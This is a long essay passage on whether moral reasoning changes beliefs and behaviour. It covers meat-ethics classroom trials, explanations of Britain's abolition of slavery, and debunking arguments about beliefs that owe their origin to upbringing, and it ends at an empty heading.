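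*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) tested whether students buy less meat after a class on the ethics of eating it. Peter Singer, who compared reasoning to an escalator, expected that they would, and so did Cokelet. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect, because he had found that philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to condemn eating meat but reported eating it about as often.

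The trial involved 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, in 2017. For one week, about half of the discussion groups studied the ethics of eating meat. They read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. The other groups read an article by Singer about giving to charity. Each group then met for 50 minutes. Students in the meat groups could also watch an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms. In an anonymous questionnaire about a week later, 43 percent of students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent in the charity groups.

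The researchers used records from campus dining cards to find out what students ate. One company's records listed the items in each purchase, and another's identified the student who had paid. A programmer matched the two by time, place and price, and codes replaced the students' names. This produced 13,642 purchases by 495 students. The researchers focused mainly on purchases of at least $4.99, about the price of a cheeseburger, to leave out most snacks and drinks. The share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52 percent to 45 percent in the meat groups and stayed at 52 percent in the charity groups.

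Only one student clearly stopped buying meat after the class, so the fall seems to have come from many students eating somewhat less meat. The researchers found no sign that the effect was fading and estimated that it lasted at least several weeks, but they had few records from the end of that period.

Another measure showed no effect. The researchers gave students ten-dollar vouchers for a campus restaurant, but only a third of the students used them, and about 10 percent of each group chose something without meat. With so few vouchers used, a difference of up to about six percentage points could have gone unnoticed. The trial also had a weakness. The teaching assistants who led the discussions chose their own topics, and all of those who taught the meat groups were vegetarians, so students may have been following their example.

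*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a second trial, from 2019, with 730 students. All were assigned Rachels's article and took part in a discussion, and about half also saw the film in class. Most of the teaching assistants were not vegetarians. Only 113 students had used their dining cards at the relevant restaurants, and the researchers compared them with 226 students who were not taking the courses. The table gives, for each trial, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat.

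| Trial and group | Before the class | After the class |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, meat ethics with optional film | 52% | 45% |
| 2017, charity | 52% | 52% |
| 2019, meat ethics with film | 51% | 37% |
| 2019, meat ethics without film | 50% | 47% |
| 2019, students not taking the courses | 52% | 53% |

Without the film, the three-point fall could easily be due to chance. When the researchers included small purchases, meat purchases fell from 30 percent to 25 percent without the film, which was barely statistically significant, and from 30 percent to 21 percent with it.

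The film made no detectable difference to what students said they believed. Among students who answered questionnaires before and after the class, the share who thought eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 percent to 54 percent, and the film group changed no more than the other. At the end of the class, students could pledge anonymously to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and 36 percent of the film group did so, compared with 41 percent of the other group. The footage may therefore have affected what students bought without affecting their opinions. But the researchers had purchase records for fewer than 60 students in each group, so they could not estimate the film's effect precisely. They had hoped to follow students for a year or more, but the COVID-19 pandemic closed the campus restaurants.

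### Argument, information and emotion

These trials are good evidence that a class can change students' opinions and, to a smaller extent, their behaviour, but they don't show that the argument was responsible. Schwitzgebel and his co-authors suggest that the class could have worked through argument and facts, through emotion, or through social influence. Leaving out the film does not rule out emotion, since Rachels's article is about animal suffering and may upset people too.

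The teaching assistants' own diets seem to have mattered little. In the second trial, meat fell from 30 percent to 23 percent of purchases among students with vegetarian assistants, and from 28 percent to 23 percent among those with non-vegetarian assistants. Classmates may have mattered more, at least for the pledges. Five percent of students pledged in one discussion group and 79 percent in another. One teaching assistant reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

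Students' opinions were also only weakly related to their purchases in the first trial, where the correlation between thinking factory-farmed meat unethical and buying meat was −0.13. Opinions therefore accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in how much meat students bought. Some students may already have thought eating meat was wrong, and the class may have prompted them to act on that belief. Their moral commitments would then have become stronger without their beliefs changing, much as income may affect how people vote on abortion without affecting what they think of it.

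A trial by Jalil and colleagues, which Schwitzgebel and colleagues summarise, relied more on information. The participants were 215 students in ten economics classes at Occidental College in Los Angeles. Half of the classes spent about 55 minutes hearing about the effects of meat on the climate and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet, and the rest heard about economic inequality. In the first group, meat fell from about 58 percent of lunch and dinner purchases to about 54 percent. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, it slowly returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year. But in a 2023 follow-up, Jalil and colleagues reported a reduction that lasted three years.

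Jalil's students had heard about the climate and their own health, and a student who eats less meat to stay healthy has not changed any moral commitment. Facts alone may therefore explain part of the effect at Riverside too. To isolate the argument's effect, researchers could give two groups the same facts about pig farming and ask only one group to compare the pigs with dogs. If that group then ate less meat than the other, the comparison would be the likely reason.

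*Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 137 Princeton students in a moral philosophy course and 62 students who were not taking it. At the beginning and end of the semester, the students gave their views on 12 controversies from the course, such as abortion and immigration restrictions, and said how much each view rested on intuition and how much on deliberation.

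The philosophy students changed their views more than the others, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Those who came to rely less on intuition changed their views slightly more, while those who came to rely more on deliberation only became more confident. Haidt's account does not predict that a course of arguments would change people's views, and a simple account of deliberation does not predict that more deliberation would leave their views unchanged. But consistency reasoning might produce this pattern, since discovering that two of your intuitions conflict is a reason to trust at least one of them less. However, the finding depends on students knowing what their judgments rest on, and Haidt's interviews suggest that people are often wrong about that. The students had also chosen to take the course.

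### From students to societies

Moral arguments might change what some students think and buy without having had much to do with the large moral changes of the past. Rehren and Blunden argue that nobody yet knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress, by which they mean improvement in the moral beliefs of a whole population. They mainly criticize *A Better Ape* (2022), in which Kumar and Campbell argue that consistency reasoning has made societies more equal and more inclusive.

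Rehren and Blunden object that the effects in experiments are too small. A shift of half a point is less than a tenth of the scale that Schwitzgebel and Cushman used, whereas people who came to support gay marriage reversed their earlier judgment. Rehren also reviewed experiments that encouraged or prevented reflection, and most found no significant effect on moral judgments. Research on moral reasoning relies heavily on dilemmas like the trolley cases, which may reveal little about how people think about equality.

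An average shift of half a point could mean that everyone moved half a point, or that one person in eight moved four points, from one side of the question to the other. The dining-card records suggest that most of the effect on meat purchases came from many small changes. But in the Princeton study, the philosophy students were significantly more likely than the others to switch sides on an issue.

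Small changes could also add up. If each conversation about an issue moved someone half a point and the change lasted, eight conversations would take them from 2 to 6 on a seven-point scale. But if half the accumulated change wore off before each new conversation, they would never move more than one point from where they started. Rehren and Blunden know of no studies that measure how often people engage in moral reasoning in everyday life, or how long the resulting changes in belief usually last. The change in Horne's participants lasted hours, and the meat trials covered weeks or months but mainly measured behaviour.

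Moral judgments also change without any obvious argument. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) reports a study in which people judged the same six dilemmas three times, about a week apart. If people had changed their answers for good reasons, most should have kept their new answers the third time, and open-minded people should have changed more often. Rehren concluded that reasons could not easily explain the changes.

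Kumar and Campbell also rely on history. They argue that people learned more about the groups they had excluded, noticed that their moral judgments were inconsistent and revised them. According to Rehren and Blunden, a historian who wants to show that better knowledge caused better moral beliefs has to establish three things:

- **The two went together in the same people.** Suppose 40 people in a town of 100 learn how factory farms treat pigs, and 40 people come to oppose factory farming. If they are the same 40, learning may have changed their minds. If they are a different 40, it cannot have, although the totals for the town are identical.
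- **The knowledge came first.** People who get to know members of another group tend to be less prejudiced, but they may have sought out the contact because they had already become less prejudiced. Similarly, public speakers may take up a cause after opinion has begun to move.
- **Nothing else caused both.** Growing prosperity, for example, could make people more curious about strangers and also more willing to care about them.

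Even then, the historian would have to show that reasoning connected the knowledge to the new beliefs. Learning that a group suffers may simply make people feel sorry for its members. Studies suggest that contact between groups reduces prejudice mainly by making people less anxious and more empathetic, and less by increasing their knowledge. Rehren and Blunden know of no historical case with the data needed to show all this, so they consider the historical argument unworkable for now.

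Economic explanations of moral change have to meet the same three conditions, and Conley and Kelly's re-analysis of 30 studies shows how hard that can be. Rehren and Blunden also do not discuss the meat trials, which have some features the trolley experiments lack, including a real moral question and a record of what people did.

May and Kumar's work suggests a further reply, that reasoning and emotion can work together. In consistency reasoning, feelings make people notice a conflict, and reasoning can then change their feelings. May and Kumar cite evidence that people who give up meat on moral grounds come to find it disgusting, although they were not unusually prone to disgust before. May and Kumar also think that attitudes to homosexuality changed partly because people felt empathy for gay friends and relatives, and then abandoned principles that conflicted with that empathy. A finding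 that empathy matters to moral change would therefore not rule out consistency reasoning.

But if a surge of sympathy also counts as evidence for the model, it is hard to see what would count against it. Its defenders need a prediction that sympathy alone would not explain. For instance, they could predict that a man who comes to accept his gay brother will also change his mind about gay strangers, including those he dislikes.

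Rehren and Blunden's criticism also applies only to the idea that reasoning causes moral change directly, by changing the minds of a large part of the population. Reasoning could instead cause it indirectly, if a few people reason their way to a new moral belief and the rest adopt it because respected people hold it, the law requires it or their neighbours expect it. Experiments on ordinary people could then find that arguments have little effect, even if the change would never have begun without an argument.

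## Why Britain turned against slavery

In 1787 British ships were carrying tens of thousands of Africans a year to slavery in the Caribbean, and most people in Britain had never signed a petition about it. By 1838 Parliament had banned the trade and freed the people enslaved in Britain's Caribbean colonies. Some historians attribute this change to the British economy, and others to religion and moral argument. The two explanations are easier to separate here than in most cases because the main moral argument was a century older than the campaign against slavery.

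### From Germantown to emancipation

In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent their fellow Quakers a protest against slavery. They appealed to the golden rule, that people should treat others as they want to be treated, "making no difference of what generation, descent or colour they are". They reminded their readers how much travellers at sea feared meeting a Turkish ship and ending up as slaves in Turkey. Hare's argument about the creditor works much the same way. The local meeting thought the matter too weighty to decide and passed it on. The yearly meeting then declined to judge it, because slavery concerned so many other places. Philadelphia's Quakers did not forbid members to own slaves until 1776.

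According to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, most Britons in the mid-eighteenth century already thought slavery immoral because it violated every man's right to liberty. In 1772 a court stopped a master from shipping James Somerset, an enslaved man, out of England, and many people understood the decision to mean that nobody could be a slave on English soil. But Kaufmann and Pape find no significant group that wanted to act against the slave trade or slavery overseas before the early 1780s.

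Quakers unsuccessfully petitioned Parliament against the slave trade in 1783. Four years later, campaigners founded a national society to abolish it. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) reports that nine of its twelve founders were Quakers, and that in 1788 about 11,000 people in Manchester, a fifth of the town, signed a petition. Many households also stopped buying sugar grown by slaves. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how a conservative backlash against the French Revolution then delayed the movement until the early nineteenth century. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807.

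Many abolitionists expected slavery itself to decline once planters could no longer import people. When it did not, they began to campaign for emancipation, which Parliament approved in 1833. The act turned enslaved people into "apprentices", who had to keep working for their former owners until 1838. It also gave the owners £20 million, about 5 percent of Britain's GDP, but gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

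### Whether slavery still paid

The historian Eric Williams gave the best-known economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery helped pay for Britain's early industry, but that industry then outgrew the colonies. British law gave West Indian planters a protected market for their sugar, and manufacturers came to see this protection as an obstacle to selling their goods elsewhere. New producers such as Brazil also made colonial sugar less profitable. On this account, the planters lost their political support because they had become a burden. This resembles Marx's idea that property relations can begin to hold back production.

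Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the timing was wrong. The New York Review of Books summarises his figures, which show that Britain's trade with the West Indies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The West Indian share of British overseas trade did not begin a long decline until well after 1807. Kaufmann and Pape put the peak of that share at 21 percent, between 1803 and 1807, when British colonies produced more than half of the world's sugar.

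The decline came after the 1807 ban. Over the next 35 years, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Kaufmann and Pape attribute this to the ban, because competitors could keep importing slaves. Williams's explanation therefore fits 1833 better than 1807. The planters were weaker by 1833, but partly because Parliament had already passed a law against their interests.

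Kaufmann and Pape also estimated that the whole effort, including the naval campaign to stop other countries' slave ships, cost Britain an average of 1.78 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They estimated that about 5,000 Britons died in the effort, most of them from disease. By comparison, rich countries gave 0.23 percent of their national product a year in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

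Government spending made up little of the cost. Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts account for 0.05 percentage points and the compensation to owners for 0.09. The largest items are the business Britons gave up in the slave trade, at 0.55, and lost exports to the British West Indies, at 0.54. Such estimates depend on how much business Britons would otherwise have done, which nobody can observe. The eight items also add up to 1.95, not 1.78. The difference equals the 0.17 for lost exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the goods Britons had sold to slave traders. But even if the true cost was half as large, it would be hard to argue that Britain as a whole gave up slavery to save money.

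A Marxist could reply that national income matters less than the interests of the class in power. Kaufmann and Pape answer that the campaign's own supporters bore some of the cost. Its core supporters were middle-class Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England), who paid taxes and bought sugar like everyone else. Some of them also lost trade. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 even though they expected to lose exports to Africa.

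Britons were willing to pay only so much to oppose slavery. From 1835 to 1846, duties that protected free-grown British sugar from slave-grown competition cost British consumers at least £5 million a year. Parliament then decided to equalise the duties, so Britons could buy cheaper sugar from Cuba and Brazil while their navy chased the ships that supplied those countries with slaves. The patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), but at best they reduced the trade modestly. The trade fell most after Brazil, under British pressure, passed its own law against it in 1850.

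Historians now disagree about how much of Williams's argument is correct. Kaufmann and Pape wrote in 1999 that his claim of decline was discredited. His claim that slavery helped Britain to industrialise is better supported, and Figueroa and Fouka cite research from 2022 in its favour. Harvey and Draper (2024), in *Britain's Debt to Slavery*, report that there is still no consensus on how important slavery was in British history. Slavery could have helped to finance factories and still been profitable when Parliament banned it, so evidence for the claim about industry does not support the claim of decline.

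Recent accounts tend to combine causes. In *‘Slavery had gone unchallenged for two centuries’*, Walvin and Radburn both give weight to religion and public feeling. Walvin thinks the economic explanation has become the general view this century but leaves out a wider revulsion against cruelty, including cruelty to apprentices and animals. Radburn adds that trade with India was overtaking Caribbean slavery, so Britain could end slavery without endangering the empire. British mills also kept using cotton grown by American slaves. In the same discussion, Katie Donington points out that profits varied between colonies. Jamaica was faltering, partly because its soil was exhausted, while British Guiana stayed highly profitable until abolition.

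Richardson's *Principles and Agents* (2022) attributes the pressure on Parliament mainly to public opinion. Britons thought of themselves as a free people while enslaving Africans abroad, and this tension became a political issue from the 1770s, just as British slaving reached record levels. On this account, the inconsistency contributed to Britain's turn against slavery. In a review of the book, Mitchell (2023) notes that the people who brought about abolition did not all relate to the principle in the same way.

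### Why an old belief became a campaign

The historian Christopher Brown asks why people who had long thought slavery wrong began to act against it only in the late 1780s. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his book *Moral Capital*, he compares them to people today who know that meat production is cruel and eat meat anyway. He thinks it is unusual for people to act on their principles, so explaining why Britons believed slavery was wrong does not explain the campaign against it. By that standard, many Britons' belief that slavery was wrong was hardly a moral commitment.

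Brown argues that Britain turned against slavery because of the American Revolution. Until then, people across the empire had kept quiet about slavery because it benefited everyone except the enslaved, and colonists would have resisted any attempt by London to interfere. When Britain and the colonies quarrelled in the 1770s, American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery and Britons blamed American planters. These accusations made slavery a political issue, though little changed at first. After Britain lost the war, a campaign against the slave trade also offered the humiliated country a way to feel virtuous again.

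The quarrel could have this effect only because people already had moral doubts about slavery. As Brown points out, nobody can blame an opponent for something that doesn't seem wrong. Those doubts were therefore one cause of Britain's turn against slavery, and the war gave people a reason to use them.

Brown thinks almost all the abolitionists had other purposes too. Quakers began by withdrawing from slavery themselves, to show what it meant to be a Quaker. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the most important person in the English movement, wanted to make a name for himself. But reasoning also influenced Clarkson. In 1785 he won a Latin essay competition at Cambridge on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. He later wrote that on the road to London he had stopped and thought that, if what he had written was true, somebody should end slavery.

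Kaufmann and Pape also find that universal principles were not enough to make people act. Many Dissenters saw the planters, the aristocracy and the leaders of the Church of England as one corrupt group, and they feared that God would punish the nation for this corruption. They saw ending slavery as part of reforming England. Brown says that none of the abolitionists thought freed people should be fully equal, and nearly all of them expected them to go on working on plantations.

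The Dissenters succeeded without winning over the whole country. Their three largest groups made up about 3.5 percent of English adults in 1807 and about 6 percent by the mid-1830s. But the two main parties were often evenly matched, so a small group that cared intensely about one moral issue could hold the balance of power and change the law. According to Kaufmann and Pape, Dissenters and their allies gave the reform-minded Whigs their margin of victory in 1832 and could then demand emancipation.

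In a two-part 1985 article, the historian Thomas Haskell offered a different explanation of why distant suffering began to trouble people. Most people do not feel responsible for a stranger starving on another continent, although they could sell what they own and fly out to help. Haskell thought people feel responsible only when they have a familiar, practicable way to help. Markets gave them more ways to do so. A merchant who agrees to deliver sugar in eighteen months has to keep promises to strangers and think about the distant effects of what he does today. Once people were used to acting at a distance, it became harder for them to see a slave's suffering as something they could do nothing about.

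Haskell was answering the historian David Brion Davis, who had argued that antislavery suited industrial employers because it made wage labour look free by comparison. Haskell's explanation does not depend on class interest. It also explains why the golden rule could move people in 1787 after being ignored for a century, since a rule about how to treat others has little effect if nobody feels responsible for what happens to them. But it does not easily account for slave traders, who had plenty of practice at long-distance commerce. A Liverpool merchant who insured a slave ship and sold sugar on credit had learned everything that Haskell thought people learn from markets, and he used it to run the slave trade.

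### Power, protest and argument

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson doubts that argument was the main reason people turned against slavery. In *Moral bias and corrective practices* (2015), she examines the American campaign against slavery and concludes that traditional arguments such as the golden rule were largely ineffective against slaveholders' biases. Slaveholders could accept the rule but deny that it condemned slavery. They might say that a judge would want to be released if he were the convict, but that this does not oblige him to release the convict. They concluded that the rule required them to be kind masters.

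That reply assumes that slavery is as justified as the convict's sentence. Anderson thinks slaveholders missed such flaws because power biases moral reasoning. A man who owns a plantation benefits from believing he deserves it, and the people with most reason to disagree are not free to contradict him. Reasoning more in private will not help much if he uses it to defend what he already believes, as Haidt thinks people usually do, so he needs others to challenge him in ways he can't ignore.

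Anderson has two kinds of challenge in mind. One is contention, which includes petitions, boycotts, escapes and revolts. The other is what she calls experiments in living, in which people try a new arrangement and see whether the predicted disasters happen. The Prindle Institute, which interviewed her, compares this to scientific inquiry. One of her examples is John Newton, a slave-ship captain who later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts that Newton was deeply religious but had no scruples about the slave trade. Although he had always known the golden rule, he looked back on the trade with horror only later in life, when the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it seriously.

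Enslaved people did much of the contending. Gelien Matthews, who contributed to the same discussion as Walvin and Radburn, describes how abolitionists in Britain used the revolts in Barbados in 1816, Demerara in 1823 and Jamaica in 1831 to argue for reform. In 1823 Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the campaign in Parliament, told MPs that only justice towards the enslaved would make the colonies secure. That warning could move an MP because he had come to see slavery as unjust, or just because he feared another revolt, in which case contention changed his vote but not his moral beliefs.

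Anderson's evidence also concerns the people who were hardest to persuade. American slaveholders gave up slavery after losing a war, and British planters did so after Parliament voted to abolish it. Argument may work much better on bystanders, such as the Britons who signed abolition petitions. Most of them owned no slaves and had less reason to deceive themselves. The abolition society founded in 1787 appealed to their consistency with a picture of a kneeling man in chains and the question "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?"

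Victims also don't always have to contend for themselves. In 1824, campaigners founded the society that became the RSPCA to protect animals from cruelty, though animals could not campaign for themselves. Anderson could answer that people contended on the animals' behalf. But people need a reason to start contending for others, and moral argument might give them one.

The political philosopher Joshua Cohen (not G. A. Cohen) argues in "The Arc of the Moral Universe" (1997) that the injustice of slavery helped to end it. Enslaved people have basic interests in material well-being, autonomy and dignity. Slavery is unjust because it disregards those interests, so nobody could expect the enslaved to agree to it freely. The same interests lead them to work slowly, run away and revolt, and owners have to spend heavily on force. This puts slave societies at a disadvantage against societies that provoke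 less resistance. Other people also come to recognise the injustice and campaign against it.

Cohen argues that the interests that led enslaved people to resist also make slavery unjust. This is his answer to the objection that those interests explain the resistance on their own, so calling slavery unjust adds nothing, since prisoners also try to escape when their sentences are just. Because the same interests are involved, calling slavery unjust identifies what was wrong with it everywhere and explains why resistance kept recurring in places that otherwise had little in common.

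The British case supports only part of Cohen's account. Kaufmann and Pape report that the sugar debates of the 1840s showed the public that free labour was less efficient than slave labour, so injustice did not make British slavery fail in the market. Slavery had also survived resistance for thousands of years. The account fits the revolts better. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, enslaved people rose in 1791 and eventually ended slavery themselves. The Jamaican revolt helped persuade British abolitionists and MPs that slavery could not continue peacefully.

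### Social change and moral learning

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams thinks that moral progress usually begins when people come to understand a concept such as justice more deeply, and that reformers then put the new understanding into practice. The philosopher Julia Hermann argues instead that moral progress comes mainly from changes in socio-economic conditions and in what people are able to know. In Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices*, she adds that beliefs and practices change each other, because people work out what justice requires partly by drafting laws and trying out policies.

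As Brown recounts, British abolitionists first tried to ban the slave trade, then to register slaves so that planters could not smuggle in more, and then to improve conditions on the plantations. When the planters would not cooperate, the campaigners moved on to gradual emancipation and finally to immediate emancipation. They learned from the failure of their own policies what it would take to end slavery. It is harder to show that socio-economic change was the main cause of Britain's turn against slavery, because beliefs and social conditions may have worked together.

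The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi also wants to restore what she calls a materialist element to the explanation of progress. In *Précis* (2025), a summary of her book *Progress and Regression* (English edition 2025), she denies that societies change simply because individuals change their opinions and then their conduct. She argues that social movements matter, but that they depend on crises and on weaknesses in the existing order. The American war was a crisis of this kind.

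Jaeggi's more controversial claim is that whether a change counts as progress depends on how it happens, not on whether the result meets a standard fixed in advance. Many people would say instead that abolishing slavery was progress because slavery is wrong. For Jaeggi, a society progresses when its members learn from experience and solve problems, including failures in their usual ways of solving problems. It regresses when something blocks that learning. She hopes this approach can judge societies without ranking them by how closely they resemble the West.

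Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, replies that without an independent standard, people cannot tell learning from its opposite or decide whose problems count. A planter who can no longer buy slaves after 1807, for example, might find that more children survive if pregnant women do less field work. He might then change the women's tasks and keep his plantation going with a new generation of slaves. He would have learned from experience and solved his problem. To deny that this is the right kind of learning, Jaeggi would have to say that the enslaved women's problem, which is slavery, matters more than his.

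Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, accuses Jaeggi of "cryptonormativism", meaning that she relies on moral convictions without stating them. His counterexample is the Wannsee Conference of 1942, where Nazi officials used what they had learned to plan the murder of millions of Jews more effectively. He also denies that progress always requires learning. A country that lets gay couples marry may simply be opening an existing institution to people it had excluded for no good reason.

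Jaeggi could answer that the planter and the Nazis were not really learning, because they shut out the experience of their victims. That seems right, but it assumes that the victims' experience must count, a moral standard that slaveholders rejected. The objection is to her criterion of progress, so her claim that movements succeed partly because of crises could still be true.

### Timing, place and supporters

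The explanations make different predictions about when a campaign would succeed, where it would be strongest and who would join it. The table leaves out Hermann and Jaeggi because their accounts are too general to predict particular dates or supporters.

| Explanation | Timing | Place | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery had stopped paying (Williams) | After colonial trade declines | Countries with failing colonies | People who want free trade |
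| People accepted a consistent argument | Soon after the argument spreads | Wherever people hear it | People of every class |
| Markets widened responsibility (Haskell) | As long-distance trade grows | The most commercial countries | Merchants above all |
| A political crisis gave old beliefs a use (Brown) | Soon after the American war | Britain and its former colonies | Groups with other causes to advance |
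| Resistance and protest forced the issue (Anderson, Joshua Cohen) | Soon after revolts and mass petitions | Where people can organise or rebel | First the enslaved and their allies |
| Industry gave opponents of slavery more power (Figueroa and Fouka) | As industry grows | Industrial districts | Manufacturers with no income from slavery |

Neither Williams's explanation nor argument alone correctly predicts the timing of the slave trade's abolition in 1807. Brown's explanation does much better, since the American war ended in 1783, the year the Quakers first petitioned Parliament. But he designed it to fit those dates, so they are not an independent test of it. Emancipation in 1833 came soon after a revolt in Jamaica, a mass petition and a reform of Parliament that had weakened the planters' allies. These three events were too close together for their dates to show which mattered most.

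Comparisons between countries raise a difficulty for Haskell's argument. The Dutch were among the most commercial people in Europe, but they never had a mass movement against slavery and did not abolish it in their Caribbean colonies until 1863. Brown thinks other countries acted only because of Britain's example or power, although Haiti is an exception.

Within Britain, industrial areas did support abolition more. Figueroa and Fouka traced some 12,000 petitions against the slave trade and slavery to about 9,000 parishes in England and Wales. They had no yearly figures for local industry, so they used the coal under each parish and, separately, its medieval water mills as indicators of where industry was likely to grow. As the country industrialised, petitions increased by about 19 percent more in the parishes with the most coal than in those without any. The estimate is over four times its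 standard error, even after allowing for similarities between parishes up to 50 kilometres apart, the kind of problem that Conley and Kelly found in other historical studies. Industrial parishes also petitioned more for parliamentary reform and Catholic rights, but they did not send more petitions *in favour* of slavery, so they were not simply more likely to petition about everything.

This pattern could arise without industry changing anyone's moral beliefs. In Figueroa and Fouka's model, a group joins the campaign if

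*v* > *s* + *c*/*d*

where *v* is the value that the group places on abolition, *s* is its income from slavery, *c* is the cost of campaigning, and *d* is how much its joining raises the chance of success. Suppose *v* is 10, *s* is 2, *c* is 1 and *d* is 0.1. The right-hand side is 12, so the group stays out. If the group then grows richer and more influential, so that *d* rises to 0.2, the right-hand side falls to 7 and the group joins. Its values and its income from slavery are the same as before. Its joining may also make campaigning cheaper for others, who then join in turn.

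Individual records suggest that manufacturers took a leading part. One of the few surviving petitions, from Manchester in 1806, has 2,348 signatures. Genealogists identified the occupations of 281 signatories, including 43 manufacturers and 42 textile workers. Since workers far outnumbered factory owners in the town, Figueroa and Fouka conclude that manufacturers were much more likely to sign. However, the genealogists relied on trade directories, which mainly listed people in business, so many of the unidentified signatories may have been workers. Still, the manufacturers tended to sign on earlier pages.

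Parliamentary votes in 1833 allow a better comparison of interests and values. MPs with industrial interests were 36 percentage points more likely than other MPs to cast at least one antislavery vote, and 27 points more likely after adjusting for party, religion, slave ownership and the character of their constituencies. But they were so few that industrial interests alone account for only about 2 percent of the variation in votes. MPs linked to slave ownership were about 20 points less likely to cast an antislavery vote.

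MPs' views on trade made no significant difference to their position on slavery, although Williams would expect supporters of free trade to oppose it. Merchants were no more likely than other MPs to oppose slavery, even after adjusting for slave ownership, whereas Haskell would expect them to be. Income from slavery doesn't explain everything either. About 30 percent of merchant MPs had links to slave ownership, compared with 7 percent of titled MPs, but the titled MPs were no more supportive of abolition. They also used fewer words about harm and fairness in their speeches, while industrialists used more of them whatever the subject. That suggests a difference in values as well as in interests, although politicians may choose their words to suit an audience.

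Religion mattered at least as much as industry at the beginning. Figueroa and Fouka looked up 3,463 prominent men who were adults by 1787 and found that 162 had joined the abolition society. Being a Quaker predicted membership most strongly, followed by having manufacturing interests, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. Quakers fit the economic model well, because few of them still had income from slavery to lose. But they had little to lose largely because they had already decided that slavery was wrong and had expelled members who took part in the slave trade.

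## Whether a social origin discredits a moral belief

As Britain industrialised, petitions against slavery increased most in parishes with coal. A Manchester manufacturer who learned this might have wondered whether he opposed slavery only because of where he lived and how he earned his money. Coal has no bearing on whether slavery is wrong, but historical evidence alone cannot settle whether the discovery should have made him less sure of his belief.

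### The argument and its premises

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief is unjustified because its cause has no connection with its truth. Applied to upbringing or class, it runs as follows:

1. A person holds a moral belief because of their upbringing or social position.
2. Causes of this kind are no more likely to give people true moral beliefs than false ones.
3. The person has no other support for the belief.
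4. Anyone who learns that all this is true of one of their beliefs is not justified in keeping it.
5. So a person who learns it about a moral belief is not justified in keeping that belief.

The studies of ploughs, kinship and land titles support premise 1 at most. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, and evidence about where beliefs come from isn't enough to establish it. People can check a thermometer by comparing its readings with the temperature, but to check whether a landed estate is a good place to learn about justice, they would have to compare the beliefs learned there with the correct ones, and people disagree about which those are.

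Disagreement gives premise 2 some support, even if we don't assume which side is right. The child from the mill town and the child from the landed estate contradict each other about who should vote. If half of all children grow up in each way and simply absorb what they hear, at most half of them are right. That is a reason to doubt upbringing as a guide in general, but one of the two upbringings could still be a good guide.

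The argument's conclusion is that a belief is unjustified, not that it is false. Inferring that a belief is false because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. The child on the estate may have learned from self-interested parents that only property owners should vote, but the parents' self-interest doesn't make the belief false.

Some appeals to origins don't make this mistake. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, gives the example of someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine. She should become less sure of this belief, even though the hypnosis doesn't show that it is false. Similarly, a student who discovers that his favourite biology textbook is badly out of date should become less sure of what he learned from it.

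An origin can also support a belief. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. Similarly, a labourer may believe that the law protects labourers poorly because he has worked for three employers who cheated him. His class explains why he believes this, but it also put him in a position to find out how well the law protects labourers.

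### Oxford and Harvard

G. A. Cohen, who defended Marx's theory of history, grew up in a communist family in Montreal and remained an egalitarian all his life. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), he used a mainly non-political example to ask what people should think about convictions they owe to their upbringing.

In 1961 Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work, largely because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, even though both groups knew the same arguments. The distinction is between statements that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements whose truth depends on how the world is, such as "some bachelors are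 rich".

Cohen concluded that "in some sense of 'because', and in some sense of 'Oxford'", he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford. This disturbed him, since studying at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound. To keep the belief, he had to think he had been lucky in his choice of university. But if he gave it up on these grounds, he would apparently have to give up many of his other convictions too, and people do not normally think such convictions irrational. He suggested setting the problem aside.

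The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought there was no problem. Either Cohen has good reasons for his belief or he doesn't, and if he does, he can count himself lucky that his education led him to them. Vavova objects that this would let people ignore even the strongest evidence that their thinking had gone wrong, as long as the evidence was about them and not about the question they were considering. For example, the woman who believes that Portland is the capital of Maine could keep her belief and count herself lucky that the hypnotist was well informed.

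### When to become less confident

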